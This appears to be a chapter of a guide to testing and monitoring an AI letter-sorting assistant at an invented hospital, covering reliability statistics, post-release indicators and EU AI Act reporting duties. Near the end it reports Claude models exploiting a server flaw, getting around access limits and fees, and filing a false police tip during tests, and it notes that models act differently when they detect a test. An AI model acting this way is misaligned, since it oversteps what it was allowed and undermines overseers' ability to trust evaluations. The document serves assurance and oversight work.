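After searching for undesirable implications, the invented hospital can run a trial to look for any it missed. Suppose the assistant sorts 3,000 consecutive letters. Clerks act on its marks, and doctors reread every letter before anyone books an appointment. The doctors look for serious errors, which here means faults that the limit on missed urgent letters doesn't cover, such as losing a letter or attaching it to another patient's record. They find none, but they do find six minor kinds of failure, such as a clinic's name cut short on the screen, and each kind appears once.

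The trial can put an upper limit on how common the assistant's serious errors could be and give a rough estimate of how many failures are of kinds nobody has seen. It can't show that the assistant makes no serious errors, which is what the supplier would like to report.

### The rule of three

If the assistant makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of letters, it handles a single letter without one with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* independent letters, the probability of no serious error at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

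(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 letters, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a year of 40,000 letters, that would be 40 serious errors. The figure happens to equal the hospital's target for missed urgent letters, but these errors would be in addition to the missed letters.

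The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The limit is the rate above which a trial with no serious errors would have had less than a one in 20 chance of happening. To lower the limit to one serious error a year, the hospital would need 120,000 letters without one, or three years' supply. For any system, showing with 95% confidence that something happens no more than once a year takes three years' worth of cases without it.

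If the doctors had found even one serious error, the 3 in the formula would have become about 4.7, and the limit would have risen to 63 errors a year. The managers should fix the length of the trial in advance, because a supplier who could restart the count after each failure would eventually get a clean run.

An overall limit can also be low even when the rate in a small group is high. Only about 60 of the 3,000 letters are urgent, so the trial has tested about 60 times for a fault that affects only urgent letters, and the limit for those letters is about 5%. That is still 40 letters a year, but all of them would come from the 800 patients for whom delay matters most. The earlier test on 600 urgent letters is more informative about such faults.

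### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

The managers also want to know how often the assistant will fail in a way that the trial didn't reveal. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for problems of this sort while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate divides *s*, the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, by the number of cases:

*s*/*n* = 6/3,000 = 0.2%

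To see why this works, suppose that any one of the trial letters had arrived last. It would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other letter had shown the same kind, which is true of six letters in 3,000. The next real letter is in almost the same position, so its chance of showing a new kind of failure is about 0.2%. Over a year, that is about 80 letters with a kind of failure that nobody saw in the trial. There may be fewer than 80 different kinds, since one unseen fault could account for most of these letters.

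The capture-recapture estimate concerned how many hazards remain to be found. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) instead address how often people will encounter them, which they argue matters more when deciding whether to release software. For example, ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

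They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but that is true only on average. If a kind of failure has probability *pᵢ* per case, it adds *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected estimate and *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller, to the expected true value. The hospital has only one trial, so its estimate can still be too low. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples.

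The managers should therefore treat 80 as a rough central figure, not a maximum. If no kind of failure appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 144 letters a year. The figure also depends on how the doctors group failures. If they decided that two of the six were the same scanner fault, only four kinds would have appeared once, and the estimate would fall to 53 letters.

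The estimate covers only what could have come up in the trial. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs. In one example, 447 routes through the code had appeared exactly once after 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new route was about seven in a million. That figure holds only for inputs the generator can produce. Likewise, the hospital's trial gives no evidence about handwritten letters if it included only typed ones, or about slow effects such as clerks' loss of practice.

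### The limits on proving very high reliability

A longer trial might bring the hospital's limit down to a tolerable level, but this is rarely possible for systems in which one failure could kill many people. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. If the software only just met that standard, testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

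Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding just the last fault needed to reach the standard would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. The hospital's assistant is closer to this case than to an aircraft, because a computer can process letters much faster than they arrive. But doctors must also check each answer, so their reading time would limit the size of the trial.

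Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failure. On one mathematical description of that ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

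The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half. If the hospital's managers knew only the trial result, they should put the chance of a serious error in the next 3,000 letters at 50%. The chance of a whole year without a serious error would be 3,000/43,000, or about 7%.

The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that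 would mean 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

In a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, one engineer called Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting cars onto the roads in large numbers. A large fleet's record can later show whether that decision was right, but it isn't available when the decision has to be justified.

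The driver-assistance architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed has a target of one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take about 300 million failure-free hours. Running day and night, one vehicle would need 34,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 34 years.

What a test can show depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence, so none of this sets a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who claimed they had set one, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it is hard to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

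### What prior evidence can add

Managers usually have evidence about a system beyond the results of a trial, which may include a hazard analysis, earlier test results and the supplier's history. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the trial by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it as results arrive. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and few assessors could justify that much detail. When a trial produces no failures, the unjustified details can determine the answer.

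Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states one belief that the evidence can support: with confidence *θ*, the failure rate is no higher than a demanding goal, *ε*. The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If the claim is that the rate is at most *p*, and *n* cases pass without failure, the result is:

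confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula describes the least favourable case, where meeting the goal and missing it are hardest to tell apart. Either the system only just meets the goal, or it misses the goal with a true rate just above the limit the assessor wants to rule out.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this to RAND's problem. If an assessor is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

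For the invented hospital, suppose the goal is at most four serious errors a year (0.01%) and the claim is at most 40 (0.1%).

| Confidence before the trial that the assistant meets the goal | Confidence in the claim after 3,000 clean letters | Clean letters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | About 5,700 |
| 50% | 94% | About 3,300 |
| 90% | 99% | About 830 |

The same trial can therefore leave one assessor almost certain and another doubtful. An assurance report that gives only the final figure leaves out the most important part of the argument, which is where the initial confidence came from.

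A supplier's good record is weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected probability that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successful products would justify 90%, but only if they resembled the new one and "success" meant meeting an equally demanding goal. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on simple safeguards that engineers can verify by conventional methods. At the hospital, a short program could count the letters that arrive and the marks that come out, and raise an alarm if the numbers differ. Engineers could check that program thoroughly, which would be a better reason to expect few lost letters than any claim the supplier makes about the model.

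The method can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however many clean letters arrive, so the hospital could never use this prior to claim fewer than four serious errors a year. It can also require far more testing than the standard method once failures occur. In an example with one death and a stricter safety claim, Zhao and colleagues found that the standard method required 243 million miles and theirs required 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

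### Five assumptions and how they fail

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the conditions in which the system will be used. At 40,000 letters a year, 3,000 consecutive letters arrive in about 27 days. A trial in May would include no winter flu and perhaps none of the doctors who start in August. Drawing letters at random from all of last year would fix that but miss anything new this year. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testing an AI system properly may require more data than anyone can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so a clean trial at a different hospital cannot replace a local one.

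The formulas also assume independence, which means that a failure on one letter does not make a failure on the next more likely. Real faults often come in clusters. If a scanner fault spoils either a whole day's letters or none, the hospital has in effect run 27 trials, not 3,000. By the rule of three, there could then still be up to about 40 bad days a year, each affecting around 110 letters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had influenced one another, so a test with hundreds of agents may contain far fewer independent trials than it seems to.

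Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. In some situations, a perfect record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is because a system that rarely starts to fail but then keeps failing would also produce a perfect record, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against that pattern. They also found that unless an assessor has a minimum level of confidence before testing starts, even favourable results eventually reduce confidence.

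A third assumption is that the system doesn't change. If the supplier repairs the six minor faults after the trial, the hospital will release a version that nobody has tested on 3,000 letters. The repairs are probably improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one could increase the failure rate by any amount. The hospital should at least repeat the trial on the same letters to look for new faults, though passing letters the supplier has already seen is weaker evidence than passing new ones. The driver-assistance architect deals with frequent updates by planning to collect evidence across the next four or five releases. That makes the work manageable, but adding up the hours from different versions requires an argument that none of the changes made the system worse. Strigini accepts that systems normally do change, but defends the calculation as a best case, because a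 claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic.

The trial must also detect the failures that occur. If the doctors notice only 80% of serious errors, the limit rises from 40 a year to 50, and if they notice half, it rises to 80. The managers can estimate this share by planting known errors among the letters and counting how many the doctors find. Some failures don't show in the outcome. For example, if a family doctor phones about a lost letter, the patient may still be seen on time.

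The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether to override a driverless car's planned movement. If the log shows that the software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even an assessor trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The hospital's doctors should therefore record what went wrong with each letter, not just tick a box marked "error".

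Finally, the system must behave the same way in the trial as in use. Clerks may check the assistant's marks more carefully when they know that doctors will reread every letter. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that advanced language models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some follow rules more closely when they detect a test. This matters most for general-purpose models that carry out long tasks, and probably less for a model that only scores letters. Where it happens, a larger test doesn't help, because every extra case has the same bias. The hospital can reduce the problem by using real letters on the normal system and not mentioning a test in the file names or instructions.

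### Wording the evidence supports

If the managers have checked these assumptions, they could write: "In a trial of 3,000 consecutive letters, doctors found no serious errors by version 1. The trial rules out a serious error rate above 0.1%, or about 40 a year, with 95% confidence if future letters resemble these, errors occur independently, and doctors noticed every serious error. We estimate that about 80 letters a year will show a kind of failure that did not appear in the trial, but the number could be much higher. The trial could not detect effects that take longer than a month to develop."

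The same evidence doesn't support any of these shorter versions:

| Unsupported wording | Why the trial does not support it |
|---|---|
| "The assistant makes no serious errors." | A rate of 0.1% would still produce a clean trial about one time in 20. |
| "There is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%." | A probability for the rate itself requires a prior, which the managers would have to state and justify. |
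| "There will be at most 40 serious errors next year." | The limit applies to the long-run rate. Even at exactly 0.1%, chance alone would push the count above 40 in almost half of all years. |
| "The trial found 99.8% of the ways the assistant can fail." | The 0.2% is a share of letters, not of kinds of failure. Many rare kinds could remain. |
| "Version 2 is at least as safe, because it only fixes faults in version 1." | The trial didn't include version 2, and a repair can introduce a new fault. |
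| "The assistant has no unforeseen undesirable implications." | The trial covered failures that doctors could see in individual letters over 27 days. |

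## Monitoring after release and withdrawing the claim

The trial result for the invented hospital holds only if future letters resemble those in the trial, and the managers can check this only as the letters arrive. The claim about unforeseen effects depends even more on later events. A search that ended in March provides no evidence about a letter template that family doctors adopt in June. Without an end date, the claim would stand until someone happened to notice a problem.

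The claim expires after the 12 months in the scope statement, and the managers must then show with new evidence that it still holds or stop making it. Kapusta and colleagues add that any declaration of assurance must depend on the work of maintaining it. By that rule, the claim would also lapse if the hospital stopped counting missed letters, even if the assistant was working well.

According to HSToday's *Foundations for Achieving Trustworthy AI Outlined in New Research*, DNV considers one-time assurance insufficient because models, data and operating conditions all change. It recommends monitoring in real time, regularly updating the evidence and re-evaluating risk. DNV sells assurance services, so it benefits if customers need them continuously, but the hospital's dependence on letter templates and supplier updates supports the same conclusion.

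### Turning assumptions into indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been harmed. For example, if a developer claimed that a car rarely loses track of a cyclist, the indicator would count every loss, including those that put no cyclist in danger. Average sorting time at the hospital is less informative, because it can rise or fall without showing which part of the argument has failed.

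The managers can go through the assurance case and give each assumption an indicator of this kind.

| Assumption | Indicator | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| New letters resemble those in the test | Urgent letters missed since release | 14 in six months |
| The model receives every page | Pages scanned minus pages received | One letter with a difference |
| The supplier announces every update | Marks on a fixed set of past letters, run again each week | One changed mark |
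| Specialists have free appointments | Days from urgent letter to appointment | Longer than before release |
| Clerks can still sort by hand | Share of urgent letters they miss in a regular sample | More than 10% |
| The search found every undesirable implication | Effects reported that are not in the register | One |

The fixed set of letters would reveal a change to the cut-off score even if the version number stayed the same, provided the assistant normally gives the same letter the same mark. Only the final row directly measures unforeseen effects. Its alarm level has to be one, because a single unforeseen effect disproves the claim.

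Kapusta and colleagues distinguish monitoring the system from collecting other information, such as operators' feedback, new regulations and reports of failures. At the hospital, that would include asking the supplier what has gone wrong for its other customers. Some of these activities run continuously, others at set intervals or after particular events. Each alarm should go to a named person with a deadline for responding.

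### Eighteen misses where the test predicted eight

In the first six months after release, the invented hospital receives 20,000 letters, of which 400 are urgent. For simplicity, suppose the assistant sorts them all. In the earlier test, it missed 2% of the 600 urgent letters. At that rate it would miss 8 of the 400, but the hospital finds that it missed 18, or 4.5%.

If every urgent letter independently has a 2% chance of going astray, the probability of exactly *k* misses is:

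P(*k*) = C(400, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from 400. Adding the probabilities for 18 or more misses gives 0.0014, or about one in 700.

This calculation treats 2% as the exact rate, although it came from only 12 misses. A fairer calculation estimates how often a single unchanging rate would produce such different results before and after release. Together, the test and the first six months contain 1,000 urgent letters and 30 misses. If those misses were spread at random among the 1,000 letters, 18 or more would fall among the latest 400 about one time in 50. The managers should still assume that something has changed until an investigation shows otherwise.

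The 18 misses are within the promised limit of 5%, which allows 20 in 400 letters. At the same pace, the hospital would miss 36 letters in a year, below its target of 40. But a manager who checked only the limit would overlook that the new letters do not resemble the test letters, and that resemblance was the reason for expecting the assistant to stay within the limit. The 95% interval for the new results, by the Wilson formula used earlier, runs from 2.9% to 7.0%. If the hospital must show that the long-run rate is at most 5%, these results are not enough.

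The limit may not even have held. A missed letter stays in the ordinary pile until a specialist sees the patient or somebody asks about it, so some patients from the sixth month may still be waiting. If the hospital has found only nine in every ten misses, the true number is 20, which is the limit.

#### Choosing the alarm level

An alarm level of 14 would have warned the managers earlier. The count would reach 14 within six months only about 3% of the time if the true miss rate were still 2%, but about 94% of the time if the rate had risen to 5%. At a true rate of 5%, an alarm set to go off only when the count passed 20 would do so in only 44% of cases.

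If 18 misses were spread evenly over six months, the 14th would come in the fifth month. The managers can update this count daily without causing extra false alarms, because the count only goes up and the level applies to the whole six months. If they tested each week's miss rate separately, chance alone would eventually produce a bad week.

They should also count misses by group. Letters about patients who need an interpreter made up a tenth of the urgent letters in the test. If the same is true after release, there would be about 40 in six months, and the 5% limit would allow two misses. A third would put the group over its limit while the total still looked acceptable.

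### A rise in letters marked urgent

Counting misses would not reveal that family doctors had learnt to exaggerate their letters with phrases the assistant ranks highly. Exaggerated letters produce false alarms, so the miss rate could stay the same or even fall.

Suppose the assistant marks 100 letters as urgent in the first month and 150 in the sixth, while the total number of letters received stays the same. If the average were still 100, most months would fall between 80 and 120, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Specialists judge that 65 of the marked letters were urgent in each month. False alarms therefore rose from 35 to 85, or from 35% of urgent marks to 57%.

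The managers can use the other indicators to distinguish between several possible causes of the rise. If more patients were seriously ill, specialists would confirm more of the marks. If the supplier had lowered the cut-off score, more letters in the fixed set would also receive urgent marks. If neither has happened, the incoming letters have probably changed. The managers can then look for phrases that have become more common and practices whose share of urgent marks has jumped.

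Even that would not prove that doctors were trying to influence the ranking, because a new template might ask them to list warning signs they used to leave out. The managers should talk to the doctors before accusing anyone. Whatever the cause, the hospital would have to respond if the share of false alarms exceeded the threshold in the scope statement.

### Complaints and the review of surprises

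Indicators cover only what someone thought to measure. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to regularly identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks, using evidence such as how a system performs in use. It also asks them to consider how to track risks that have no metric, and to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against results. NIST leaves the methods to each organisation.

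Patients can't complain about the assistant unless they know the hospital uses it. When the hospital writes to confirm a referral, it could tell the patient that software helps sort referrals and give a phone number for complaints, with interpreters available. Staff would record each complaint with the referral letter it concerns, so that they can notice several complaints about the same clinic. A clerk would also check the referral letter within a day, as the scope statement requires, because the patient may need help before the investigation is finished.

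There may be many problems even when few patients complain. If patients who need an interpreter account for a tenth of urgent letters but make no complaints, the managers should phone some of them to find out whether they know how to complain.

When someone reports an effect missing from the register, the managers can classify it with the decision procedure described earlier. They should also ask which indicator should have detected it. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever a potential unanticipated risk is found, so the hospital can reassess before the effect harms someone.

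### Correcting, restricting or withdrawing

The review can lead to three responses, alone or in combination:

- Correct the fault. The supplier changes the assistant, and the hospital tests the new version and gives it its own register and release date.
- Restrict the use. Clerks take back the letters the assistant handles badly, and the managers narrow the claim to match.
- Withdraw the claim. The managers stop calling the assistant trustworthy and tell everyone who relied on that statement, including patients' representatives and any hospital that bought the product on their recommendation.

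The managers can sometimes withdraw the claim without switching off the assistant. Staff used to miss 10% of urgent letters. At that rate they would have missed 40 of these 400, while the assistant is known to have missed 18, so returning all the sorting to staff could harm more patients. The managers could keep using the assistant, have doctors reread a sample of the ordinary pile, and say openly that they are investigating a higher miss rate than the test predicted. But if the assistant were leaking patients' records, they should stop using it at once, whatever its miss rate.

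The managers should decide before release who has the authority to withdraw the claim. The project's leader is a poor choice because they have the most to lose from a withdrawal. Making withdrawal the default also helps. If the review of an alarm has not ended by its deadline, the claim lapses until someone renews it. Otherwise, an inconvenient investigation can go on for months while the hospital still describes the assistant as trustworthy on its website.

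### Monitoring and reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring in proportion to the risks. They must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. In the example, the duty would fall on the supplier, but much of the data would have to come from the hospital.

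Article 73 covers serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident counts even if the system caused it indirectly, so putting an urgent letter in the wrong pile could qualify if the delay seriously harmed the patient.

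The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident, are:

- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to repair the assistant quickly should therefore report the incident first and keep a copy of the faulty version. If the assistant counted as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and other incidents would be reported through the medical device system.

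The rise from 8 expected misses to 18 would not be a serious incident in itself, though a single missed letter might be. The Article 73 deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never looked for incidents would rarely have to report one. Article 72 addresses this by requiring providers to look for them.

#### When the duties begin

Articles 72 and 73 are in the Act's ninth chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they bind only providers of high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in sections 1 to 3 of the third chapter, which have been postponed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amending regulation by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In practice, the duties should therefore begin with those rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the kind of system.

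According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will receive some serious-incident reports and will be the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in 2025, it was also preparing guidance on how providers of high-risk systems should report. The hospital need not wait for the amendments or the guidance, since its contract can already require the supplier to report within 15 days.

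### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case from October 2026 shows how long unforeseen behavior can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of actions that the company's Claude AI models took on real websites and servers during tests and internal use: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

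Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a site that collects tips about unsolved murders, the model submitted a Philadelphia police form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learnt of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

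Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that a review of transcripts, the records of what the models did, uncovered most of the cases. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic looked for the most severe incidents first. That order makes sense for a large backlog, but it means that reviewers get to minor surprises last.

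#### An indicator that would have caught it

The relevant assumption is that a model under test will not send anything consequential to people outside the company. An indicator for this assumption would count the forms that models submit to outside websites. An alarm for every form would be useless in a test on random web pages, because every search would set it off. But an alarm for free text sent to a police force, court, hospital or other authority could have alerted someone on 18 July. Holding such forms until a person approved them would have been better, because the alarm would have come only after the tip was sent.

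Police forms are easy to identify as a risk after an incident, but the same alarm might miss less obvious cases. Testers should therefore plant dummy forms of many kinds on websites they control and count how many submissions the system catches. They should also record the time to detect an incident separately from the time to report it, because more monitoring would speed up detection, while faster decisions would speed up reporting.

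A complaints channel would probably not have helped, because the police did not know that an AI model had written the tip. But according to Rijo, the operator of a link-shortening service did contact Anthropic. If automated requests identified the company behind them, more outsiders could do the same.

In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Rijo points out that Anthropic's report does not give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how often the models behave this way, or tell later whether the changes have helped.

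### Whether a corrected surprise counts against trustworthiness

Under the definition drafted for the hospital, if a version of the assistant causes an undesirable effect that isn't in the register, the claim is false for that version, even if the fault is later corrected. For example, the supplier's fix in June wouldn't undo the wait of a patient whose letter the assistant overlooked in March.

The rule may seem unfair to organisations that monitor carefully. A hospital that rereads letters will find more unforeseen problems than one that doesn't, and if every such problem means the hospital can no longer call its assistant trustworthy, its managers have a reason to stop looking. A supplier might also delay telling its customers about a fault.

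Part of the answer is to judge the version and the organisation separately. The claim about the first version was false, but finding the fault quickly, telling the people affected and repairing it are evidence that the organisation will deal well with the next fault, and there will probably be one. The managers can make a new claim about the repaired version once they have tested it and searched for related effects. The new register then includes the previously unforeseen effect, with its own threshold.

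A corrected surprise should reduce confidence in the next version more if it lasted a long time, harmed many people, caused harm that nobody could undo, or was discovered by a patient rather than the hospital. If the supplier repairs three separate faults in the handling of scanned pages within a year, there are probably more, and a fourth repair would offer little reassurance. Two unrelated surprises in a year of thorough checking may be a better record than none in a year when nobody looked, so the hospital should publish the number of letters its doctors reread alongside the number of surprises they found.
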